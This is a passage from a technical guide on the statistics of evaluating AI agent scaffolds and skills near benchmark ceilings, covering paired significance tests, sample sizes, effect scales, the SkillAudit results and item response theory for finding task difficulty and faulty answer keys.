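If every discordant pair is a fix, the formula reduces to *p* = 2/2ⁿ. Five fixes and no breaks give 2/32, or 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A single paired run therefore needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. For Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the *p*-value would be 0.125 even if the scaffold fixed all four failures and broke nothing.

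*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study of automated software tests, had this problem. Three of its four usable programs were at or near a ceiling of 98.6% to 100%, which left few discordant pairs for one of its comparisons. It reports the result as "no effect detectable at this design's power" rather than "no effect". Showing that the effect is negligible would require an equivalence test.

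The same limit applies to graded scores, such as the share of checks a program passes. An evaluator can use a sign-flip test for these:

1. Subtract the baseline score from the score with the scaffold on each task, and average the differences.
2. Consider every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the differences. If the scaffold does nothing, each assignment is equally likely.
3. Calculate the average for each assignment. The *p*-value is the share of assignments whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

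Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the nonzero differences matter in a sign-flip test. With *k* nonzero differences, there are 2ᵏ ways to assign the signs. In the best case for the scaffold, all the differences are positive, and only the observed assignment and the one with every sign flipped are that extreme. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/2ᵏ. With five nonzero differences this is 0.0625, so a ten-task test with five ties cannot reach 0.05, however large the gains on the other five tasks.

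This can easily happen in practice. Han and colleagues used a sign-flip test with ten tasks per skill, and 69% of their individual pairs tied. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI judges with human ones on eight or fewer clips at a time, and some comparisons were not significant at the 0.05 level even though every discordant clip differed in the same direction.

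A one-sided test for improvement would halve the smallest *p*-value to 0.031. But the evaluator must choose it before seeing the results, and it cannot establish harm, which is the larger risk when the baseline is high. Adding more tasks is a better remedy. Repeated runs can also help by breaking some of the ties. For example, a task that passes its single run in each condition may pass 80% of the time without the scaffold and 95% with it over many runs.

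### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeated runs are still necessary when the model's temperature is set to zero, even though that setting should make it always choose the most likely next token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. In one pair of runs they traced, the outputs matched for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and passed.

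With several runs per condition, the evaluator should calculate each task's pass rate with and without the scaffold, then run the test on the differences, one per task. Treating every run as a separate task would overstate the evidence. To account for this, *GYROval* (2026) recommends the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*r* − 1), where *r* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task. With ten runs on each of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

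Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, but Wang measured both across many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger, so averaging can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a suite of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Pairing their results by question lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

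Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs on a fixed set of 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power). With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the evaluator needs 9 runs per condition to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Their agents passed between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, and scores vary less near the maximum. At a pass rate of 95%, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 1 point if the tasks vary independently, so 15 runs per condition would be enough to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures account only for prediction noise, which is the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

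If an automatic process writes the scaffold, running one finished scaffold repeatedly does not measure how good the process is. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates how many times an evaluator would have to repeat the whole process to tell two such processes apart. For a true gap of 3.4 points, the number ranges from 5 repetitions per process on SpreadsheetBench to 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For a gap of 1.2 points, it ranges from 33 to 181.

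Tasks from the same code repository can also be related, because a scaffold that helps with one may help with the others for the same reason. In the software-testing study above, one program contributed 64 of the 105 discordant pairs in the main comparison, although the McNemar test treats each pair as independent. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding a term for how differences within the same group of tasks vary together. Clustered errors can be more than three times as large as simple ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

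How to group tasks for resampling depends on the claim. Kevin and colleagues wanted an average over many skills, so they also resampled whole skills with all their tasks, which made the interval around their average lift about a third wider. For a claim about a single skill, the evaluator would group related tasks.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. Han and colleagues note that the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories. With so few, the evaluator can apply the sign-flip test to whole repositories, flipping the signs of all the differences from one repository together. At least six repositories must then have a nonzero total difference for the result to reach significance.

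### Testing many scaffolds

An evaluator who tests 20 useless scaffolds at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of approving at least one, if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false approval. It compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) reports 30 McNemar tests comparing a model with a rival, of which 28 had results below 0.05 before this correction and 26 after it.

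For a large catalogue, an evaluator may accept a few false approvals as long as they are a small share of all approvals. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep that share small. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × rank/*m*, and approves everything up to and including that one.

Chettupalli and Dingari applied the correction to published results for 87 skills, each with 18 pairs, and the number of approved skills fell from 27 to 21. To check the approvals, they repeatedly split the data in half, approved skills using one half, and measured the lift of those skills on the other. The average lift was 45 points for skills approved without the correction and 57 points for those approved with it.

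Even with a single scaffold, checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of approving one that doesn't help. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, an evaluator who repeated a standard test after every new pair, and stopped at the first *p*-value below 0.05, approved between 20% and 34.5% of useless skills. The simplest protection is to fix the number of tasks in advance and test once.

An evaluator who wants to stop early can use a sequential test. In the version Chettupalli and Dingari recommend, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each pair, bets part of it that the scaffold will do better. If the scaffold is useless, the stake will not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore approve the scaffold as soon as the stake reaches 20. In simulations with a 10-point lift and 80% power, this took 148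 pairs on average, compared with 137 for a fixed-size test. Rejecting a useless scaffold took 227 pairs, so the sequential test needs most of its extra pairs when the scaffold doesn't work.

### How many tasks a 95% baseline needs

For 80% power at the two-sided 0.05 level, the approximate number of tasks is

*N* = 7.85 × *V*/*δ*²

where *δ* is the smallest lift worth detecting, as a fraction, and *V* is the variance of the differences between the two conditions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. With one run per condition, *V* is the share of discordant pairs minus *δ*².

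The evaluator does not know *V* in advance, but Wang found that for many suites and pairs of models it is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. At a baseline of 95%, *V* is about 0.0475. A scaffold that halves the failures has a lift of 2.5 points, so *N* = 7.85 × 0.0475/0.025² ≈ 600 tasks. The evaluator should expect about 22 fixes and 7 breaks. The exact McNemar test is slightly stricter than this approximation and needs about a tenth more tasks.

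The evaluator needs the fewest tasks when the scaffold never causes a failure on a task the model solves alone, and the model gives the same result every time. In that case, the evaluator needs only enough tasks to be fairly sure of seeing the scaffold fix six failures.

| Lift at a 95% baseline | Share of failures prevented | Tasks if nothing breaks | Tasks by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20% | about 790 | about 3,700 |
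| 2.5 points | 50% | about 320 | about 600 |
| 4 points | 80% | about 200 | about 230 |

By the same rule, the smallest lift that a suite of 500 tasks can reliably detect is about 2.7 points, so a scaffold would have to prevent more than half of the failures for its effect to be detected reliably. The minimum would be higher if the tasks were related, because Wang's measurements don't account for clustering.

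Wang's rule comes from comparisons between different models, and one model with and without a scaffold may vary less. The repeated baseline runs from the ceiling check give a better estimate. If a task passes with probability *q*, the difference between two independent runs of the bare model has a variance of 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the average over all tasks estimates the prediction noise. In the invented 100-task example, it comes to about 0.034, compared with 0.055 by Wang's rule. The evaluator then has to add an allowance for the scaffold helping some tasks more than others.

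Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. If 80% of the 0.0475 is prediction noise, five runs per task in each condition reduce *V* to 0.0095 + 0.038/5 ≈ 0.017, and the evaluator needs about 215 tasks instead of 600 to detect the 2.5-point lift. That takes 2,150 runs, compared with 1,200 for 600 tasks run once in each condition. If suitable new tasks are available, adding them takes fewer runs to detect the gain and also tests the scaffold on a wider range of work.

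## Expressing a gain when the baseline is high

An evaluator can express the difference between the two scores in a paired comparison as a gain in percentage points or as a reduction in failures. For example, a rise from 96% to 98% is a gain of 2 percentage points, and it also halves the failures. Both descriptions are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two models gains more from a scaffold.

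### Four scales for the same change

Let *b* be the baseline and *s* the score with the scaffold, both as fractions, and suppose that the highest attainable score is 1. There are four common ways to state the change:

- percentage points: 100 × (*s* − *b*)
- share of headroom closed: (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)
- ratio of error rates: (1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*)
- difference in log-odds: ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] − ln[*b*/(1 − *b*)]

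Odds are the number of passes per failure, so a pass rate of 96% means odds of 24 to 1. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old. It carries the same information as the difference in log-odds and is easier to read.

| Change | Points | Share of headroom closed | Ratio of error rates | Odds ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% to 50% | +17 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.0 | +0.71 |
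| 50% to 75% | +25 | 50% | 0.50 | 3.0 | +1.10 |
| 96% to 98% | +2 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | +0.71 |
| 96% to 86% | −10 | −250% | 3.50 | 0.26 | −1.36 |

A gain in percentage points gives every task the same weight, whatever the baseline. This measure suits a firm that wants to know how many more of its 10,000 monthly tasks will succeed, since a 2-point gain always means 200 more.

The share of headroom is the same for two scaffolds if they prevent the same share of failures. The physicist Richard Hake introduced it in 1998 to compare courses whose students started at different levels, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside percentage-point gains for skill files. If the highest attainable score is 100%, the ratio of error rates is 1 minus this share. This no longer holds when faulty tasks lower the attainable maximum. With a baseline of 94.2% and an attainable maximum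 of 97%, a scaffold that reaches 95.6% closes half of the headroom but leaves 76% of the failures.

On a log-odds scale, two scaffolds add the same amount if they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of unsanctioned behaviour by language models, prefers this scale because it counts 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as about the same change. Other scales compare these changes differently, and the scores alone don't determine which scale is right. The second change is twice as large as the first as a share of headroom, but about an eighth as large in percentage points.

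When both systems have high baselines, the relative scales nearly agree. Going from 96% to 98% halves the failures but barely changes the number of passes, so almost all of the change in the odds comes from the failures. The choice of relative scale matters more when an evaluator compares a strong model with a weak one.

The ratio of pass rates is a poor substitute for any of these, since it would be only 1.02 for the same change. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) shows that ratios of success rates and ratios of failure rates can rank two groups in opposite orders. It compares COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy in 2020. The ratio of death rates was larger for people in their forties (8.3, against 2.4 for people in their sixties), but the ratio of survival rates was larger for people in their sixties (1.20 against 1.07). Odds ratios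 and differences in points give the same ranking whether one counts successes or failures.

### Where the scales break down

The share of headroom closed becomes erratic as the headroom shrinks. If the bare model passes 99 of 100 tasks, one more pass gives a share of 100% and one fewer gives −100%. At a perfect baseline, the share is undefined. The share has no lower limit for losses, so a 10-point fall counts as −20% from a baseline of 50% and −250% from a baseline of 96%.

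Education researchers had the same problem with students who did well on the first test. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) describes one remedy, normalized change, which runs from −1 to +1 and divides a loss by the baseline instead of the headroom. The fall from 96% to 86% then becomes about −10%, meaning that the scaffold caused a net loss of about 10% of the earlier passes.

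Averaging shares across suites can also mislead. Suppose one suite falls from 99% to 98% and another of the same size rises from 50% to 75%. The shares of failures removed are −100% and +50%, which average −25%, although the scaffold removed almost half of all the failures. It is safer to add up the failures first and calculate one share from the totals.

Log-odds are infinite at a score of 100%. The usual remedy is to add a half to both the number of passes and the number of failures. If a scaffold lifts a model from 96 passes out of 100 to 100, the odds ratio is then about 9. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives about 43, so the odds ratio depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

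An evaluator can instead fit a logistic regression to the individual results. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* for three scaffolds that call a model several times per task, adjusting for each task and each task-model pair. The resulting odds ratio describes the change on a given task. It is usually larger than the odds ratio calculated from average scores, so the two are not interchangeable. For example, if a scaffold triples the odds of success on every task, and half of the tasks start at 50% and half at 90%, the average score rises from 70% to 85.7%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.6.

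Changing the scale does not restore information that the ceiling has removed. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* reports simulations in which, as the ceiling effect grew, the estimated difference between two groups shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed, both with raw scores and with scores transformed to a log-odds scale. Equivalence tests then supported the conclusion that the groups were equal. A narrow interval around zero is therefore weak evidence that a scaffold doesn't help if most of the tasks were at the ceiling.

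### SkillAudit's results on three scales

The choice of scale reverses one of the main comparisons in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, the June 2026 SkillAudit study. A language model wrote three scenarios for each of the 226 skills. For each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged one run with the skill and one without it against the same checklist. The lift is the difference in the share of checks passed. Each configuration had between 581 and 652 scenarios left after the researchers dropped those with timeouts or judging failures.

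| Configuration | Baseline | Lift in points | Share of headroom closed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 24.8 | 67% | 4.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 18.3 | 77% | 5.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 20.7 | 59% | 3.2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 16.4 | 82% | 6.5 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 18.5 | 66% | 3.7 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.4% | 13.0 | 63% | 3.2 |

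The last two columns are recalculated from the study's published averages and do not appear in the study itself. The model with the lower baseline gains more points in all three harnesses. By share of headroom or odds ratio, the model with the higher baseline gains more in Codex and Claude Code, but not in OpenCode. The study therefore does not clearly show whether stronger models benefit less from skills.

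Some comparisons of gains come out the same on any scale that keeps scores in order. GPT-5.4 in Codex gains more than Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode on every such scale, because it scores lower without the skills (76.3% against 79.4%) and higher with them (94.6% against 92.4%). But GPT-5.4 in Codex leads GPT-5.1 in Codex both with and without the skills. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that in such cases some rescaling of the scores can always make the two gains equal. An evaluator who says that one of these two models benefits more therefore has to defend the choice of scale.

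The ceiling explains part of the pattern in point lifts. In Claude Code, the bare agent already passed every check in 23.9% of scenarios with Sonnet 4 and 50.3% with Sonnet 4.6, the lowest and highest rates among the six configurations. Scenarios with a perfect score could not improve, so Sonnet 4.6's average lift of 16.4 points must come from the other half, where the lift averaged about 33 points or more. Skills also lowered the score in 3.8% to 10.9% of scenarios across configurations, though with single runs some of those drops are probably due to chance.

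### Why baseline and lift are correlated

SkillAudit's correlation of −0.90 between baseline and lift is weaker evidence than it looks that skills add less where the baseline is high. Much of the correlation is arithmetic, because lift is the score with the skill minus the baseline. If the two scores were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, baseline and lift would still have a correlation of about −0.71.

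Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, worked through this problem for stroke patients, whose recovery is also a later score minus an earlier one. Let *r* be the correlation between the baselines and the final scores, and *k* the standard deviation of the final scores divided by that of the baselines. The correlation between baseline and gain is then

(*kr* − 1)/√(*k*² + 1 − 2*kr*)

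For SkillAudit's six configurations, *r* is 0.91 and *k* is 0.56, which gives a correlation of −0.90. If the scores with skills were uncorrelated with the baselines (*r* = 0), the same *k* would give −0.87, and no value of *r* could bring the result closer to zero than −0.83. The correlation mostly reflects the fact that scores with skills vary about half as much as baselines do.

That narrowing may still be real. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, reply that subtraction alone does not make final scores less variable than baselines, so the difference in variability needs another explanation. One check they describe, Oldham's method, correlates the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. This correlation is zero if both sets of scores have the same spread, and it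 is −0.82 for SkillAudit.

Oldham's method cannot identify the cause, because a ceiling also narrows the spread. In one of Hope and colleagues' simulations, every patient gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, or fewer if they reached the maximum. The correlation between baseline and gain was −0.90, the same as SkillAudit's. A skill would also produce a strong negative correlation if it prevented a fixed share of failures or if stronger models needed it less.

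Six configurations is also a very small sample. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval around −0.90 would run from −0.99 to −0.33, and the interval around Oldham's −0.82 from −0.98 to −0.03. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each appear twice, in different harnesses. Using the share of headroom does not solve the problem, because that share is also calculated from the baseline. In test scores from 4,551 students, Nissen and colleagues found that this measure favoured groups with high starting scores.

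The same arithmetic affects rankings of skills. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, scored a model with and without each of several hundred skills. For 75.9% of the skills, the score with the skill was at its ceiling, so the lift was roughly 0.954 minus the baseline. Ranking those skills by lift is almost the same as ranking their tasks by how badly the model did without the skill.

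Lift does not necessarily fall as the baseline rises when scores are further from the ceiling. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations with baselines from 16.0% to 51.5% and found almost no correlation between baseline and lift in points. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), skills raised the share of requirements met by a similar amount for every model, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But when a task counted only if the agent met every requirement, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.2 points and the weaker Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8.

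The all-or-nothing rule can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. Raising the pass rate on each from 70% to 75% increases the chance of meeting all ten from 2.8% to 5.6%, while raising it from 85% to 90% increases that chance from 19.7% to 34.9%.

### What to print beside a lift

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they report deaths or recoveries. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 extension of the CONSORT reporting guidelines, recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect. When an outcome is rare, a relative effect alone can make a treatment sound more useful than it is. Failures are similarly rare when the baseline is near the ceiling, so an evaluator of scaffolds can do the same by reporting both the lift in points and the share of headroom.

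Papers should also report the baseline, because a lift of zero can mean opposite things. In Wang and colleagues' data, the model scored zero both with and without 18 of the skills, and scored perfectly both with and without another 82, so the lift was zero for all 100. Papers should also report the share of tasks at the ceiling. A reader who saw only Zhou and colleagues' small average lift could not tell that most of their tasks had little room for a gain.

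The evaluator should also give the interval and the numbers of tasks fixed and broken. Take the scaffold from the earlier example that fixes 12 of 500 tasks and breaks 2, and suppose that the baseline is 95%. The report might read:

> The model scored 95.0% without the scaffold and 97.0% with it. The lift was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5), or 40% of the headroom. With the scaffold, the model passed 12 of the 25 tasks it had failed at baseline and failed 2 of the 475 it had passed. In five earlier baseline runs, 440 of the 500 tasks passed every time.

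The share of headroom also needs an interval. Dividing the interval in points by the 5 points of headroom gives a range of 10% to 70%, ignoring uncertainty in the baseline. *SkillBuffBench* includes that uncertainty by resampling the tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating both scores from each resample. This method fails when the baseline is very high. If the bare model fails only 3 of 100 tasks, about 5% of the resamples contain no failures, so the headroom is zero and the share is undefined. The evaluator should then report the interval in points and the raw counts, and omit the share.

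## Estimating how hard each task is with item response theory

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses the results of many systems to estimate how hard each task is and how able each system is. Without those estimates, a score of 95% on a suite could mean that the tasks are easy or that the model is very good. Task difficulty matters when testing a scaffold because a small improvement changes many results on tasks near the limit of what the model can do, but very few on tasks well within it.

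### Placing systems and tasks on one scale

The starting point is a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. In this invented example, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

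The simplest model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each system an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*. The probability of a pass is

*p* = 1/[1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))]

A system's chance of passing a task depends only on the difference between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system passes half of the time. It passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% when it is three units above. The difference, ability minus difficulty, equals the log-odds of a pass, so the unit is called a logit. A scaffold that adds 0.5 logits of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65 on every task.

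To fit the model, software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a common procedure:

1. Hold the task parameters fixed and adjust each system's ability.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and adjust the parameters of each task.
3. Rescale all the numbers to a fixed origin and unit, and repeat until they stop changing.

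The third step is necessary because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the distances unchanged. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) set the mean of the abilities to about 0 and their standard deviation to about 1. An ability of 2 is then meaningful only relative to the other systems in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) contrasts such relative scores with its own scales, which do not depend on the systems compared.

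The cells can also hold counts from repeated runs, such as 7 passes out of 10, as in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). Some cells can be empty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that the abilities stay on a common scale even if different models answer different tasks. An evaluator can therefore add harder tasks to a saturated suite and still compare new results with old ones, which plain pass rates do not allow.

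A Wright map charts systems and tasks side by side on this scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for suites with fewer than about 1,000 tasks. If the baseline sits above nearly all the tasks on the map, the suite has little room to show a gain.

### Discrimination, guessing and an upper limit

In the Rasch model, the probability of a pass rises equally steeply with ability on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination *a*:

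*p* = 1/[1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

Raising ability from one unit below a task's difficulty to one unit above it increases the pass rate from 27% to 73% if the task's discrimination is 1, and from 5% to 95% if it is 3.

The choice of item response model can change how systems compare. Systems B and C in the table each pass three tasks, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability. The two-parameter model gives more credit for passing a task with higher discrimination, so it gives B a higher ability than C if Task 3 discriminates better than Task 4. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that this weighting can mislead readers who take ability to mean accuracy. In practice the difference may be small. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both models to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted better, with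 a median discrimination of 2.3, but the ability estimates from the two models correlated at 0.995.

Two further parameters limit how low and how high the pass rate can go. The guessing rate *c* is the pass rate of a system with very low ability, which is about 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options. The upper limit *d* is the pass rate of a system with very high ability:

*p* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/[1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

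An upper limit *d* below 1 means that even an excellent system sometimes fails, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool crashes. A scaffold that retries after a crash would raise *d* on the affected tasks and leave ability, *θ*, unchanged. If the evaluator's model allows the scaffold to change only *θ*, the evaluator will mistake the effect of these retries for a general improvement in ability.

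### How much one result reveals about ability

Information measures how much a single result narrows the estimate of a system's ability. It is the square of the slope of the pass-rate curve divided by the variance of one result. A steep slope means that a small change in ability changes the pass rate a lot, and a large variance means that chance obscures the change. In the two-parameter model the slope is *ap*(1 − *p*) and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

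information = [*ap*(1 − *p*)]²/[*p*(1 − *p*)] = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

A task gives the most information about a system's ability when the system passes it half of the time. Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. To get a standard error of 0.2, an evaluator needs total information of 1/0.2² = 25.

The table below compares tasks three logits below a system's ability with tasks exactly at it, all with a discrimination of 1:

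| | Tasks 3 logits below ability | Tasks at the system's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95.3% | 50% |
| Information per task | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate with a scaffold worth 0.5 logits | 97.1% | 62.2% |
| Lift | 1.8 points | 12.2 points |
| Tasks for a standard error of 0.2 | about 553 | 100 |
| Tasks to detect the lift with 80% power | about 1,760 | about 250 |

The last row comes from the sample-size formula for paired comparisons, with one run per condition. Detecting the same improvement takes about seven times as many tasks when the tasks are easy.

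Highly discriminating tasks are even more sensitive to a mismatch between difficulty and ability. With a discrimination of 2.3, the median on SWE-bench Verified, a task at the system's ability provides 1.32 units of information, but one three units too easy provides only 0.005. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take about 4,700 tasks that easy. Guessing and upper limits reduce information further. An upper limit of 0.95 cuts the information from the easy task in the table by about half, from 0.045 to 0.021, because some of its few failures no longer depend on ability.

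### Estimating ability after a perfect score

If a system passes every task, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite. The probability of a perfect score is the product of the pass probabilities on all the tasks, and each of these rises with ability, so a higher estimate always fits better. Similarly, a task's estimated difficulty is minus infinity if every system passes it and plus infinity if every system fails it, as with Tasks 1 and 5 in the example.

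Evaluators usually drop such tasks before fitting. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their initial 20,986 questions because all their text-generating models gave the same answer, usually the correct one. But an evaluator can't drop the system under test, so the usual solution is a prior, a distribution describing which abilities are plausible before any results come in. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and report the most probable ability given the prior and the results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same prior and also limits each step of the calculation to 1 logit so that extreme results can't make it diverge.

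The estimate is then finite, but it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the baseline passes 99 of 100 tasks that all have a difficulty of 0, and the same model with a scaffold passes all 100:

| | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, 99 passes | 4.60 | 3.14 | 3.90 |
| Ability, 100 passes | infinite | 3.36 | 4.48 |
| Lift in logits | infinite | 0.22 | 0.58 |

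One extra pass can therefore mean a gain of 0.22 logits, 0.58 logits or infinity, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the scaffold. An evaluator who reports an ability for a nearly perfect score should try several priors and show how much the estimate changes.

### Difficulty and headroom in existing suites

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter model to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 questions from 11 suites. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to convert a model's identity into an ability and another to convert a question's identity into its four parameters. The four-parameter formula combines the ability and the parameters into a predicted pass rate, and training adjusts both networks to fit the predictions to the observed results.

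Many questions were far too easy for the best models. Even in the harder suites, some had difficulties as low as 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. The study also measured the slope of each question's curve at the best model's ability. A slope near zero means that a better model would pass the question only slightly more often, if at all, so the slope measures each question's headroom. The slopes were low in most suites and lowest on average in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

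The suites with the most headroom also tended to have the lowest upper limits. These are the ranks of five of the 11 suites, where 1 is the hardest, the one with the most headroom or the one with the highest upper limit:

| Suite | Difficulty | Headroom | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| TheoremQA | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| ARC-C | 11 | 10 | 1 |
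| GSM8K | 8 | 11 | 3 |

Across all 11 suites, the correlation between the headroom and upper-limit ranks is −0.91. The study attributes the low limits to vague or badly designed questions. If so, part of the apparent headroom in the hard suites is unattainable. But strong models may keep failing a question either because its difficulty is high or because its upper limit is low, and it is hard to tell which from only 12 models. The ranks are also out of date, since the models included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and Claude Fable 5 has since scored 93% on GPQA Diamond.

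*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added error estimates to the same method, using 29,309 of the questions. At the ability of the best model, 88% of the questions had almost no information (less than 0.0001). When the calculation allowed for uncertainty in each question's difficulty, the share fell to 6.5%. Estimates of information can therefore depend heavily on the exact difficulty assigned to each question. The questions above the threshold are not necessarily useful, since an evaluator would need 250,000 questions with information of 0.0001 to get a standard error of 0.2.

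He also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were reliably different. This is hard to believe, because the models range from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to some of the best of their time, and with 29,309 questions the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.3 points. The wide intervals more likely come from the approximation used to calculate them.

### Using the upper limit to find faulty tasks

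An estimated upper limit can help to locate wrong answer keys. On a sound question, better models match the key more often. If the key is wrong, they match it less often. Land and Bikel used this pattern to audit seven suites with 114 models:

1. They removed the questions on which the models all agreed, along with 137 on which the most common answer was tied or invalid.
2. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which better models tended to do better.
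3. They fitted each question twice with these abilities, once with an upper limit of 1 and once with an upper limit of 0.
4. They flagged the question if the limit of 0 fitted its results better.

This flagged 874 questions. One was about business etiquette in Japan, and its reference answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the judgments of several strong models. By this standard, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong reference answer, excluding those with no clear best answer. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong reference answer or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

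Much of this success doesn't require item response theory. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key gave a precision of 91.5% among the top 200 questions. The number of models matters more. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75%.

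A flag is a reason to read the question, but it doesn't prove there is an error. On a very hard question, weak models may guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. The method also can't assess questions that every model fails, because the first step removes them. Land and Bikel looked at these separately, and an evaluator would have to do the same with the never-passed tasks in a suite.

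The flagged questions can also expose scores that are too high. On preference suites, which test whether a model picks the better of several responses, one reward model agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged questions, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have trained on the suites' data or been tuned too closely to them.

### The trouble with few systems and many tasks

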